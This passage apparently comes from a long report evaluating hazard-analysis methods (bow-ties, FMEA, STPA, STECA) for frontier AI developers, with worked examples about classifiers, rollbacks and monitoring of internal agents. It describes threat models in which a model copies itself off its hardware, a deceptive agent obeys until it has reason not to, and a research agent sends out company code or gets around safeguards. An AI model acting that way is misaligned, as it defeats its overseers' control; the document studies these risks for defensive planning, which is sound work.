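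CCPS recommends colouring each barrier by its condition: green for effective, yellow for partly effective, red for not effective, and white where there is no current information. On the day a new model is released, the classifier should turn from green to white. A developer that never updates the diagram will leave it green. CCPS also recommends regular review meetings, with five questions to ask at each. The first is whether the barriers' operating conditions have changed, and a new model is clearly such a change.

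### Two barriers validated on one test set

The two barriers against threat 1 look independent, because refusal training changes the model itself and the classifier is a separate program. But suppose the developer validates both on the same 1,000 dangerous requests, and each fails to stop ten of them, or 1%. If the failures were independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 would get past both.

Now suppose the test set leaves out one style of request, such as a question about why an experiment failed. Suppose also that 2% of real dangerous requests are in that style, and that each barrier misses half of them. Even if the barriers fail independently within each style, the share of dangerous requests that gets past all of them is much higher than the developer estimated.

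| Style of request | Share of real requests | Gets past refusal training | Gets past the classifier | Gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test set | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Not in the test set | 2% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All requests | 100% | 1.98% | 1.98% | 0.51% |

About one request in 200 gets past both barriers, roughly 50 times the developer's estimate. Multiplying the barriers' true failure rates, 1.98% each, still gives only 0.04%. This is 13 times too low because the two barriers tend to fail on the same requests.

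The same gap in the test set can cause both barriers to fail, so they don't meet CCPS's test of independence. Validation can increase the overlap in their failures, because engineers fix the failures they find and leave the ones the test set can't reveal. Adding another 10,000 requests in the same styles wouldn't help, but using separate test sets written by different people would, although the barriers could still share a weakness if they had learned from similar examples. Engineers can check for shared weaknesses more directly by collecting requests that get past one barrier and trying them on the other.

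An analyst can write "test set lacks some styles" as an escalation factor on both barriers, but the diagram doesn't prompt anyone to compare the two entries. Koessler and Schuett criticise bow-ties more broadly for assuming a linear chain of causes and ignoring interactions between controls. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, a conference paper about the CCPS project, argues that the method doesn't need to assume a linear chain, because a bow-tie can summarise the controls an organisation relies on, whatever the causal mechanism. Even such a summary is misleading if it presents two overlapping barriers as separate.

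### Bow-ties proposed for frontier AI

Koessler and Schuett sketched two bow-ties for AI developers in 2023. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, contains one, and Touzet and colleagues included another in their review of December 2025. All four are brief illustrations of the method rather than finished analyses, but they show where it is difficult to apply to AI.

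| Source | Top event | Preventive barriers | Mitigative barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and Schuett | A model copies itself during or right after training | Isolating computers from networks; requiring several people to authorise access | Physical access controls; automatic detection of copies; incident response plans |
| Koessler and Schuett | Users get around limits on access, such as rate limits | Authentication; limits per internet address; limits on devices per access key | Alerts for abnormal use; human review; suspension of accounts |
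| Gipiškis and colleagues | A model provides information on how to create bioweapons | Filtering the training data; red teaming | Checks on customers' identity; censoring the model's output |
| Touzet and colleagues | Humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent | Red teaming; limits on computing power; interpretability tools | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; incident response plans |

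The bow-tie on access limits has the most practical barriers, because ordinary web services already use authentication, device limits and account suspension. But the top event is harder to observe than it seems. A user with ten accounts can keep each one within its limit, and the developer will see ten normal customers unless it can link the accounts.

For self-copying, the preventive barriers are also established security measures, but the causes need rewriting. One of them, that the model has access to extra hardware, describes a missing barrier, and access alone doesn't copy anything. A better threat would be "the model sends its parameters to another computer", which is a definite event that a network log could record. One consequence that Koessler and Schuett list is that the self-copying may go unnoticed. If that happens, nobody will start the incident response plan, and the automatic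 detection of copies may also fail for the same reason. Of the mitigative barriers, only access controls that are already in place would still work.

The bow-tie by Gipiškis and colleagues has nearly the same top event as the release case. Reviewers with the expertise to recognise a dangerous answer can observe this event by reading stored conversations. Developers can carry out all four of the diagram's measures today, but some are not the type of barrier it shows them as. Red teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses, happens before release and does not block later requests, so under the CCPS rules it is a degradation control, like testing an alarm. Censoring the output is on the wrong side of the diagram, because it works only if a program removes the dangerous passage before the user sees it, which prevents the top event. Identity checks that keep dangerous customers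 out are also on the wrong side, although a record of who the customer is could help investigators afterwards.

Touzet and colleagues rely most on future research. A company can already limit an agent's computing power, but interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings, are less mature. Gipiškis and colleagues label the use of these tools against deception "Experimental", meaning that researchers don't yet know the measure's exact drawbacks well or that it is still at a research stage. Touzet and colleagues also describe interpretability's current results as limited. The international shutdown protocols would need governments to agree on when to use them and who gives the order, and the bow-tie does not name an existing agreement.

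Human oversight has a more basic problem as a mitigative barrier here. The top event is that humans have lost effective control, so a barrier that depends on their control may already have failed. The event is also difficult to observe because one of the listed causes is deceptive alignment, and a deceptive agent may follow every order until it has a reason not to. People might learn that they had lost control only when they gave an order that mattered, perhaps months later. A top event such as "The agent is still running one minute after an operator orders it to stop" would be much easier to detect. However, it would exclude an agent that stops when told but has already hidden a copy of itself, so that case would need its own bow-tie.

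Even a working control may have little evidence behind it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence that frontier AI controls work "severely limited", so white would be the right colour for most of these barriers.

### How the top event decides what the diagram can show

If Gipiškis and colleagues had chosen "the model writes a dangerous answer" as their top event, output censorship would have been on the correct side of the diagram, because a filter between the model and the user could then limit the consequences. Moving the top event earlier by a fraction of a second turns the filter from a preventive barrier into a mitigative one. Larger moves change which decisions appear in the diagram.

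| Top event in the release case | Position of the classifier | Role of the rollback | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service runs a model on which nobody has validated the classifier | Mitigative barrier, in unknown condition | Mitigative | On release day, from its own records |
| The deployed model gives a user seriously dangerous technical help | Preventive barrier | Mitigative | Up to a week later, from the reviewers |
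| A user produces a pathogen | Preventive barrier | Preventive, for users who have not yet had an answer | Perhaps only after people fall ill |

The first choice puts the release decision at the centre of the analysis. The threat might be "the release manager orders a wide release of a new version", and an obvious preventive barrier is deployment software that blocks any version without a validation record. An analyst working from the bottom row would be unlikely to think of that barrier, because the discussion there would be about police, laboratories and hospitals. The middle row is best for comparing the protections around a conversation. A developer could reasonably draw diagrams for both of the first two rows.

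Mistakes in choosing the top event are common even among experienced users. *Common Bow Tie Errors and How CCPS Concept Book Rectifies*, a conference paper on industrial bow-ties, lists incorrect top events among the errors. AI researchers sometimes use a looser rule. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers asked developers of AI agents to put a "risk" at the centre, which could be anything from an early cause to the final harm.

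Some problems have no obvious top event. Suppose an AI developer uses agents to write code, and engineers read 90% of the agents' changes before accepting them. As the agents improve and the engineers get busier, the share falls by two percentage points a month. After 20 months, the engineers read only half of the changes. The developer has lost much of its oversight, but nobody can name the day it happened, and no single month's decline was enough to cause it.

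A bow-tie diagram can include a slow cause if it leads to a distinct event. Corrosion can take years to weaken a tank, but the tank eventually leaks, and the leak is the top event. Oversight can decline without any such event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates "decisive" from "accumulative" risks to society and classes enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI and lose abilities of their own, as accumulative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) focuses on acute or spreading catastrophes and notes that gradual, permanent disempowerment may have a different structure.

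The formal definition of an event doesn't help much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* quotes the one from ISO, the international standards body, which is an occurrence or a change in a particular set of circumstances. A 20-month decline would fit it, but an analyst couldn't place barriers before and after the decline as a bow-tie requires.

The developer could set a threshold by defining the top event as "engineers read fewer than half of the agents' changes in a month". Managers could easily observe this and would know when to act. But reading 49% of the changes is little different from reading 51%, and the engineers might understand less and less of what they read while the percentage stayed the same.

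The developer could instead choose a definite event, such as "a harmful change by an agent goes live". Reading the changes would then be a preventive barrier, and the slow decline in reading would be an escalation factor. This decline would also weaken barriers in other bow-ties, such as those for leaked data and disabled monitoring, but would not be the central event in any of them.

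## What component-failure analyses miss, and how that has been tested

The main argument for using STPA instead of FMEA or a fault tree is that a list of part failures, however long, leaves out some of the ways a system can do harm. It has three premises:

1. Safety is a property of the whole system.
2. Parts that all meet their specifications can interact in a way that leads to a loss.
3. Component-failure analyses cover only the ways in which parts break or depart from their specifications.

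If all three are true, even a perfect component-failure analysis is incomplete.

One real accident is enough to support the second premise. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose thrust reversers, which help an aircraft stop on the ground, did not deploy when it landed. The software keeps the reversers off in the air, and it treated the aircraft as landed only if each main landing-gear strut carried 6.3 tons and the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. This landing was unusual, so the software held the reversers back for nine seconds, and the pilots couldn't override it. The plane ran off the end of the runway, crashed and caught fire, even though the software had followed its algorithm throughout.

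The argument does not show how common such accidents are. In an article for the computing association USENIX, Google engineers write that most accidents in complex systems come from interactions between components that all work as designed, but they give no count. If the true share were one in a hundred, the conclusion would still hold, but few developers would need to change their methods.

### An FMEA of the release case

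The release case has the same structure as the A320 accident. The short FMEA below covers the main parts of the release case, counting people as parts, and uses specifications that a developer might reasonably write.

| Part | Specification | Failure mode | On release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Stays within the developer's limits when tested without the classifier | Exceeds a limit | Within the limits: pass |
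| Classifier | Misses at most one dangerous answer per million conversations in its validation tests | Misses more than that | Same code and test results as before: pass |
| Reviewers | Report the correct number of dangerous answers every week | Report late or wrongly | On schedule: pass |
| Release manager | Approves only versions that have passed the tests of the model | Approves a version that has not | Tests passed: pass |
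| Deployment software | Completes a rollback within a day of the order | Takes longer or misses some users | Working: pass |

Every part passes, but the service has been in a hazardous state (H-2) since the release went live, and it gives users 20 dangerous answers a day instead of two. The classifier's row comes closest to identifying the problem. It lists the right failure mode, and the analyst would probably add the right effect, that a user gets help making a pathogen. But the test results in the row come from the old version's answers.

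Ranking the rows as in an FMECA can make matters worse. Suppose the analyst scores "classifier misses dangerous answers" 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, which gives 10 × 1 × 5 = 50. "Classifier stops running" gets 10 × 3 × 2 = 60, so the engineers work on crashes first. If each tenfold rise in the rate adds one point to the likelihood, the new version should raise the first score to 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, well above the score for crashes. But nobody updates it because the classifier has not changed.

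### Could a better specification fix this?

A defender of FMEA can reply that the analyst wrote a poor specification, and that a good one would require the classifier to miss at most one dangerous answer per million conversations *with whichever version is live*. Under that specification, the classifier fails on release day and its row contains the right warning.

Fault trees can include human and organisational errors too. The analyst could write "dangerous answers rise above two a day" as the top event and put three events under it, joined by an AND gate: the new version weakens the classifier, nobody validates the classifier on the new version, and the manager approves a wide release.

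This reply contradicts the third premise, and it is largely right about what the older methods can represent. For almost any accident, someone can write a specification that one of the parts failed to meet. Even the A320's software would fail a specification that required it to recognise every landing.

However, the analyst can add "whichever version is live" to the specification only after noticing that the classifier's accuracy depends on how the model writes. In an FMEA, the analyst goes through the parts one at a time, and no step requires comparing the classifier's test results with next month's model. In STPA, the analyst has to list the contexts in which approving a release would be dangerous, so a change of model is more likely to come up. The argument therefore holds as a claim about how analysts search for hazards, but it does not show that the older methods cannot describe the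 hazards once somebody has found them.

Two problems in the release case are also hard to fix by rewriting one part's specification. The first is that the managers want a rollback within two days of a rise in dangerous answers, but the reviewers and the deployment software together take eight days, even when both are on schedule. The developer could allow one day for the reports and one for the rollback, or get hourly reports and allow almost two days for the rollback. An FMEA analyst can check either set of limits once somebody has chosen it, but choosing between them requires looking at the reports and the rollback together.

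The second is the conflict between UCA-4 and UCA-5, which leaves the manager with no safe command. The missing command would switch off all answers about biology. Because it is not part of the system, the FMEA has no row for it and lists no failure modes for it.

Multiplying the probabilities in this fault tree would also mislead. Suppose one new version in five weakens the classifier, the safeguards team skips validation for one release in four, and the manager approves every release. Multiplying gives a hazardous release one time in 20. But the team may be most likely to skip validation when a release is large and rushed, and large changes may be the ones that weaken the classifier. If the team skips validation for half of the versions that weaken it, one release in ten is hazardous.

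There is some evidence that standard analyses can also be unable to represent unsafe behaviours that analysts already know about. Thomas and Van Houdt's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the helicopter maker Bell used STPA alongside the standard methods for a future aircraft with advanced autonomy. Bell's analysts planned to add the STPA results to the standard analyses, but found that some complex unsafe behaviours would not fit. The report's summary does not describe these behaviours, so a reader can't judge whether a more flexible fault tree could have represented them.

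Even the narrower claim about search isn't specific to STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which recommends the method to AI developers, concedes that other systematic approaches might find the same causes. An FMEA analyst who added a column headed "What does this part assume about the others?" would have a good chance of noticing the problem with the classifier.

### Are bow-ties a component-failure method?

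Carlucci and colleagues extend the criticism to bow-ties, which they set aside along with fault trees and event trees when choosing methods for their study of coding agents. In their view, all three trace bad outcomes to failures of individual parts, miss hazardous states that arise from interactions, and assume a clear triggering event that a gradual loss of control may not have.

They cite Koessler and Schuett in support, but those two group the methods differently. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees and event trees may be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic AI risks, and they group bow-ties with STPA as methods that focus on controls.

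The component-failure label does not fit the left side of a bow-tie. Under the CCPS rules, a threat cannot be the failure of a barrier, and the three threats in the release bow-tie are all things that people do while the developer's equipment is working. Defenders of the method can also point out that barriers may be organisational, such as a requirement that a second manager check the validation record before a release. The analyst can record as escalation factors that this manager is under pressure to meet a launch date, or that nobody has validated the classifier on the new version.

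The objection about triggering events is stronger, because a slow decline in oversight may never produce a top event. Separate bow-ties can also hide a conflict. The rollback is part of a mitigative barrier in the diagram for dangerous answers, but it would be a threat in a diagram for leaked conversations, because the old version has the security flaw. Two teams could each draw a correct diagram without noticing this conflict. In the STPA grid, both problems are in the row for the rollback.

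An analyst can record most interactions in a bow-tie, but the rules for building one offer little help in finding them. One remedy is to do an STPA first and transfer the results to the bow-tie. A result that would by itself cause the top event becomes a threat, and one that makes a barrier late, weak or absent becomes an escalation factor.

| Result of the STPA | Place in a bow-tie |
|---|---|
| UCA-2: The manager approves a wide release when nobody has validated the classifier on the new version | Threat to the top event "The service runs a model on which nobody has validated the classifier" |
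| UCA-7: The manager rolls back before the safeguards team has restored the old classifier | Another threat to the same top event |
| Scenario for UCA-2: A good validation result does not say which version it covers | Escalation factor on the barrier "Deployment software blocks any version without a validation record" |
| Scenario for UCA-6: The report comes only once a week | Escalation factor on the rollback, in the bow-tie for dangerous answers |
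| UCA-4 and UCA-5 together: The manager has no safe command | No place in either diagram |

UCA-7 improves the diagram most. A team that drew the bow-tie without the STPA would think of new versions as the danger. Its deployment software might let the old version through because it has a validation record, even though that record covers the old version only with the old classifier. With UCA-7 on the diagram, the team can see that each record has to name both the model and the classifier, and that the software has to check the pair.

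The conflict in the last row needs a separate note to the managers, because a developer that kept only the bow-tie after the workshop would lose this finding. The bow-tie's owners and colours still help track barriers.

### A controlled experiment with students

Experiments are needed to show how much more analysts find with STPA in practice. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment on the three methods. Leveson and colleagues had earlier concluded, from a case study of an aircraft wheel brake, that STPA identified hazards the standard aviation process omitted. Leveson invented STPA, so that assessment was not independent.

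The 21 participants were 16 master's and 5 bachelor's students, all with some experience of software in embedded systems. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided them at random into three groups of seven. The students analysed the software controllers of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and the collision warning system TCAS. They had design documents and step-by-step instructions, and they used paper templates so that differences between software tools would not affect the results.

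| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of different software safety requirements found | Significant difference, with STPA ahead of both other methods |
| Time needed | Significant difference, with STPA slower |
| How well the method could be applied to software | No significant difference |
| How understandable it was | No significant difference |
| How easy it was to use | No significant difference |

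Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested whether STPA would do better on all five measures. It did better on only one, but that one is the most important for the interaction argument. The experiment found no differences in ease or understanding, but this is weak evidence that the methods are equally easy, since an experiment with 21 people can detect only large differences.

Counting requirements also favours STPA somewhat. Inverting the seven UCAs in the release case, for example, gives seven requirements, four of them about the rollback. A fault tree gives combinations of failures, which the analyst must still turn into requirements. A fairer measure would be how many real flaws each group found.

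The participants were also beginners, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that STPA takes longer for analysts with little or no experience. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, however, the defence and aerospace company L3Harris reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques. Both results may be right if training makes a large difference, but L3Harris was reporting on its own adoption of the method, with no experimental controls described. The company also found it difficult to train people effectively without expert instructors.

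### Comparisons with real aircraft and incidents

Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise comparisons by working engineers. Three of them are especially relevant.

| System | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling system with automation and human operators | Separate expert teams used STPA, FMEA and fault trees without knowing about later incidents | Only STPA identified the design flaws that led to the incidents |
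| Unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other aircraft | Separate expert teams used STPA and functional hazard analysis (FHA) | FHA missed most of the hazardous coordination scenarios |
| Control system for an airliner's engine | Engineers used STPA after the standard analyses, independent reviews and two years of flight tests | STPA identified 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour |

The cooling-system study, which John Thomas of MIT presented in 2020, has the best design, because the teams could not fit their findings to incidents they didn't know about. The flaws in the system included software that was unsafe in certain conditions, incorrect human procedures, and unstated assumptions about the operators. However, the study covered only one system, and the choice of system could decide the result. FMEA might have done well on a plant whose worst accident began with a corroded pipe.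 The summary also omits the number of teams and the hours each spent, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

A 2017 study by MIT and the US Air Force compared FHA with STPA on the unmanned aircraft. In FHA, analysts consider what happens if each function of an aircraft is lost or goes wrong. FHA did not cover five of the nine types of unsafe coordination. Those five types account for about 45% of the known hazardous coordination scenarios. Within the other four types, FHA missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. If those four types make up the remaining 55% of scenarios, FHA missed roughly 75% of the total (45% + 55% × 55%).

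But the study was about coordination between several controllers, and its title describes an extension of STPA for that purpose. An ordinary test of FHA would also include hazards such as the loss of a sensor or an engine. The comparison also measures FHA largely against a list produced with STPA, which can't include hazards that STPA missed.

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards with STPA and another finds 12 with FMEA, and eight are on both lists.

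| Measured against | Missed with FMEA | Missed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The STPA list of 20 | 12 of 20, or 60% | None |
| The FMEA list of 12 | None | 4 of 12, or 33% |
| Both lists together, 24 hazards | 12 of 24, or 50% | 4 of 24, or 17% |

STPA would still find more hazards than FMEA in this example, but the developer would miss four hazards by dropping FMEA. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and more. The aviation summaries support the claim that STPA finds more, but to test whether it also finds everything they find, researchers would have to report the hazards that only the older method found.

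Rolls-Royce's 2014 engine study is the most persuasive in one respect, because later events matched its findings. Regulators had approved similar control systems in other aircraft without an STPA. Twice afterwards, both engines of an aircraft with such a system shut down unexpectedly during operation. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, both events happened exactly as the STPA of the equivalent system had predicted years before. The changes made to the software and the pilots' procedures after the second event matched those the STPA had already produced.

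Part of this success has little to do with interactions, though. One of the main findings was a common-mode failure that made the design violate the rules on single failures. Fault trees are meant to find such failures, so the first analysts may have missed it through oversight rather than because of their method. The STPA was also done later, and a second FMEA by new analysts might have found some of the 30 causes too.

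These three studies come from a table of about 60 evaluations and uses of STPA, which Thomas and Van Houdt describe as a selection. Most of the entries are talks from the annual STAMP/STPA workshops, where people disappointed by the method have less reason to speak. None of the summaries includes a hazard that another method found and STPA missed.

### The FAA evaluation

The FAA published Thomas and Van Houdt's report in July 2024 and reissued it in May 2025 to add an agency code. Its main part is an evaluation by about 20 specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the UN's aviation agency ICAO, and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the standard methods well.

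The specialists learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. They learned which flaws and incidents had come to light in operation only after completing their analyses. They then compared their results with the earlier teams' conclusions and the real events. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the specialists found real flaws in design, requirements and human interactions that the earlier teams had overlooked.

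The report lacks the numbers that would make this strong evidence: how many flaws the participants could have found, how many they found, and how many of their warnings matched no real event. The last number matters because an analyst who writes hundreds of scenarios will probably describe some real incidents. Also, no second group of specialists repeated the search with FMEA or fault trees in the same amount of time.

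The published results are mostly survey answers. On every question, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed, and all said that STPA offers a stronger way to identify assumptions about automation and human behaviour. Most believed that STPA would have been more reliable than current practice at catching the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. But respondents already knew what the problems were, and some had missed part of the discussion of the accidents.

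About 70 other FAA staff had given similar opinions after three earlier classes, though some had doubts. One wrote that the method was "not something we would directly use on a project", and another wasn't sure how an oversight body would use it directly. The agencies took no official position.

John Thomas was the report's first author and also co-wrote the handbook, so he had a clear stake in the outcome. The FAA sponsored the work, and John Van Houdt, the second author, was one of its two named sponsors. The specialists had less reason to favour STPA, but they had just spent the project learning it and reviewing its successes. Their agreement is good evidence that experienced regulators see a gap in current methods, but weaker evidence of how much of that gap STPA fills.

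The report also says that STPA teams typically have limited success without an experienced facilitator. This is reasonable advice, but it makes the method harder to test, because supporters can blame a poor result on the facilitator. A fair comparison would have to set the required experience in advance for both the STPA and FMEA teams.

### Google's pilot

Google's situation is closer to an AI developer's, because its engineers use STPA to analyse large software services that change constantly. Google first used STPA in 2020, according to conference slides published by USENIX (2025).

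The best-known result comes from a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in a service, and that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if it had been done at the start. Thomas, again a co-author, also reviewed the paper that cites the pilot.

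If "part-time" meant half of each engineer's week, the pilot took five months of one person's work, or a little over one month per incident. Major incidents at a company of Google's size could easily cost more than that. But the estimate of four incidents is a judgement made after the incidents had happened, when it is easier to see that a defect would have caused them. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether two engineers given the same time would have found the same defects by another method.

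The USENIX article describes a 2021 outage that shows what Google's engineers think they had been missing. Google limits the computing resources each internal service may use, and a program lowers the limit when a service consistently uses less. That year, the program received a far too low figure for one critical service and calculated a new limit well below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could stop it, but it did not notify anyone. When the change took effect, it caused a significant outage.

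An FMEA could have included the first problem, since "usage figure too low" is an ordinary failure mode for a measurement. The second problem fits the interaction argument better. The waiting period worked as designed, but it was useless because nobody had specified a message to the people who were supposed to intervene. The service was in a hazardous state for weeks, long enough for someone to fix it. The release manager who gets a report only once a week has a similar problem, though that report does eventually arrive.

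According to the article, Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated limits and much less to the information it received. They have since found the same imbalance in other systems. Google also reports that teams new to STPA in its training courses often turn out to have missing or inadequate feedback in their designs. This neglect of feedback is a plausible reason for STPA's results at Google, because an analyst who draws the control structure has to include the feedback as well as the commands.

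Later claims are larger but no easier to check. The USENIX article reports that analyses taking engineer-weeks each found hundreds of scenarios, which engineers fixed before they led to outages, but it doesn't say how many would have caused one. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that STPA caught critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. All of these accounts come from Google staff who use or promote the method. They are responsible for keeping the services running, so they have a practical reason to care whether it works, but they have not published a comparison in which another team spent the same number of weeks on the same service with a different method.

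## Desk studies of frontier developers from public documents

Google's engineers analysed services they ran themselves, but outsiders produced the published STPA studies of frontier AI developers, working from safety frameworks, company reports and research papers. Outsiders can analyse the controls a developer describes, but they can't see whether reports arrive on time or staff follow the rules.

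The two most detailed studies are about internal deployment. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines a research agent that might leak its company's code. Carlucci and colleagues examine a coding agent along with the people, software and policies around it.

### A team that sees the problem and waits

Mylius found that when developers' safety frameworks explain how the company looks for hazards, they mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. To see what STPA could add, he applied it to a scenario from a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, in which a company uses an agent to run experiments for its researchers. The agent can browse the web and can read and change files in a code repository, and the company doesn't know whether to trust it. A group of developers called the blue team maintains the safeguards,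 which include other models that check the agent's work and a human auditor who inspects suspicious results.

Mylius lists 18 hazards and develops one, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders and the company loses its intellectual property. He assumes the company's threat modelling has already produced the list. His study therefore tests whether STPA can explain a known hazard, but provides little evidence about whether it can find new ones.

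He then works out loss scenarios for four UCAs. In one of these, the blue team delays shutting down the agent after an attempt to send code out. The team has noticed the attempt, so the monitoring has worked. Mylius gives four reasons for the delay:

- The company wants the research finished, while its security rules call for a shutdown.
- The team believes that it can let the agent complete the task safely by monitoring it more closely.
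- Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- The people deciding underestimate the damage from a theft compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent keeps running and the code gets out. The company has also set a precedent for overriding its security rules when a project is urgent.

In Thomas's scheme this is a class 1 scenario, in which the controller receives correct feedback but makes the wrong decision, so a faster alarm would not help. The company could instead let the person on duty stop the agent without the research leaders' consent, and require the leaders to justify restarting it.

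That rule can cause another of the six losses on Mylius's list, lost research productivity. Suppose one alarm in 20 is a real attempt and each shutdown stops the researchers' work for a day. The company then loses 19 days of work to false alarms for every real attempt. The pressure on the blue team comes from a loss the company itself has said it wants to avoid, and STPA doesn't specify how many days of work it is worth losing to prevent a theft.

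The other three scenarios concern safeguards that don't work properly or that the agent gets around.

Anyone who has worked in a company under deadline pressure could have thought of the delayed shutdown. Mylius compares his results with the safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched for the same agent, and finds factors that the safety case would need to address. But he notes that their sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so its omissions are weak evidence that ordinary methods miss such causes. A fairer test would be to give experts in a workshop the same scenario and the same number of hours.

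### From an STPA to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The company states a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence. Mylius shows how the results of an STPA can provide this structure. The example below applies his pattern to the delayed shutdown, with illustrative wording and evidence.

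| Part of the STPA | What the company has to argue |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The agent is safe to use for internal research |
| Loss | The company will not lose its intellectual property through the agent |
| Hazard | The agent will not send sensitive data to outsiders |
| Control action | The blue team can stop the agent if it tries |
| UCA | The blue team will not delay the shutdown after an attempt |
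| Loss scenario | Research leaders cannot pressure the team into waiting |
| Mitigation, with evidence | A written rule leaves the decision to the person on duty, and records of unannounced drills show that staff follow it |

The complete argument branches at every level, since each loss has several hazards and each hazard has several control actions.

The main benefit is that staff can trace the effects of a change. If the company moves the blue team into the research department, staff can follow the links from that control action to the claims that need new evidence. In the release case, one such claim would be that engineers have validated the classifier on the version now in use. That claim would lose its evidence on release day, and a safety team that kept the links up to date would know this before the first weekly report.

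Mylius also argues that the pattern gives confidence that the safety case has not missed any causal factors. That is too strong, because the main claim follows from the smaller ones only if the lists of losses, hazards, control actions and scenarios are complete. An analyst can't prove that they are, and the diagram doesn't show when a scenario is missing.

The number of claims is another difficulty. Suppose an STPA produces 250 loss scenarios, and the company is 99% sure that it has dealt with each one. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^250, or about 8%. To be 95% sure that they are all true, the company would need to be about 99.98% sure of each. A safety case of this size is therefore much less certain than its individual claims, although one false claim doesn't necessarily lead to an accident, since other safeguards may work.

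Mylius cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases. He replies that the scenarios would still improve the risk assessments of a company that releases a model without one. This more modest use is easier to defend. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that the more detailed the analysts' model of a system is, the more likely people are to assume the system is safe because it passed the analysis. People would be especially likely to make this mistake with a safety case containing hundreds of neatly linked claims.

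### A developer assembled from public documents

In a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Carlucci and colleagues cover more of the organisation. They ask how a developer could lose control of the coding agents it uses internally. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

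The study analyses a generic company rather than a named one, as a proof of concept for the methods. Its sources include safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, California's SB 53 (a law on frontier AI) and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. It assumes that the company has reasonable safeguards, such as restricted access to sensitive files, automated monitoring of AI agents, and human review before an agent's code enters the shared codebase. Some of these safeguards come directly from public documents, and others are modelling assumptions.

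A composite like this can have a combination of features that no real company has. The delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a suspicious session comes from OpenAI, which reported that its monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The figure of roughly 30 summaries a week for human reviewers comes from Anthropic. An analyst who worried that reviewers could not keep up with the monitoring might be comparing one company's traffic with another company's staff. Carlucci and colleagues say their findings illustrate the methods and are not claims about any particular developer.

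Carlucci and colleagues list six losses to the company: theft of intellectual property, breaches of its own ethical standards or safety policies, damage to its reputation, lost revenue, legal trouble, and loss of control over its infrastructure or code. They leave out deaths because they treat society as a separate stakeholder and think mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse. Mylius also lists only losses to the company, though he notes that a full STPA might add others, such as harm to national security. This keeps both studies manageable, but it could distort a developer's priorities. The theft of a model might harm the public far more than the company, and an analysis that counts only the company's losses will tend to justify too little protection.

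The study uses three methods, each with its own question.

| Method | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Is the published plan for governing the agents complete and consistent? | About 50 points where it is incomplete or inconsistent |
| STPA | How could the controls fail to keep the system safe? | Eight hazards, 22 UCAs and about 250 loss scenarios |
| FRAM | Could controls that work as designed still weaken in everyday use? | Four patterns |

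### Commands without an owner

STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a general description. It comes from Fleming's MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), which Leveson supervised. Fleming argues there that traditional hazard analysis works best late in a project. In a conference paper, *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (2015), he writes that STECA's aims include finding hazardous scenarios and undocumented assumptions while engineers are still discussing the concept.

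The analyst starts from a "concept of operations", a document that describes who will run a system, what they may do and what information they will have. For each command, the analyst asks who gives it, what it controls and what feedback comes back. The analyst also checks whether someone is responsible for each safety task and whether controllers who affect the same process coordinate.

AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources. It has 15 controllers: five AI systems, such as a monitor and a code reviewer; four pieces of infrastructure, such as the software that restricts an agent's access; and six human roles. They then built a model with one row for each of the 21 control relationships. These five rows show the range of relationships.

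| Control action | Controller | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a change to the shared code | Human code reviewer | The change, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
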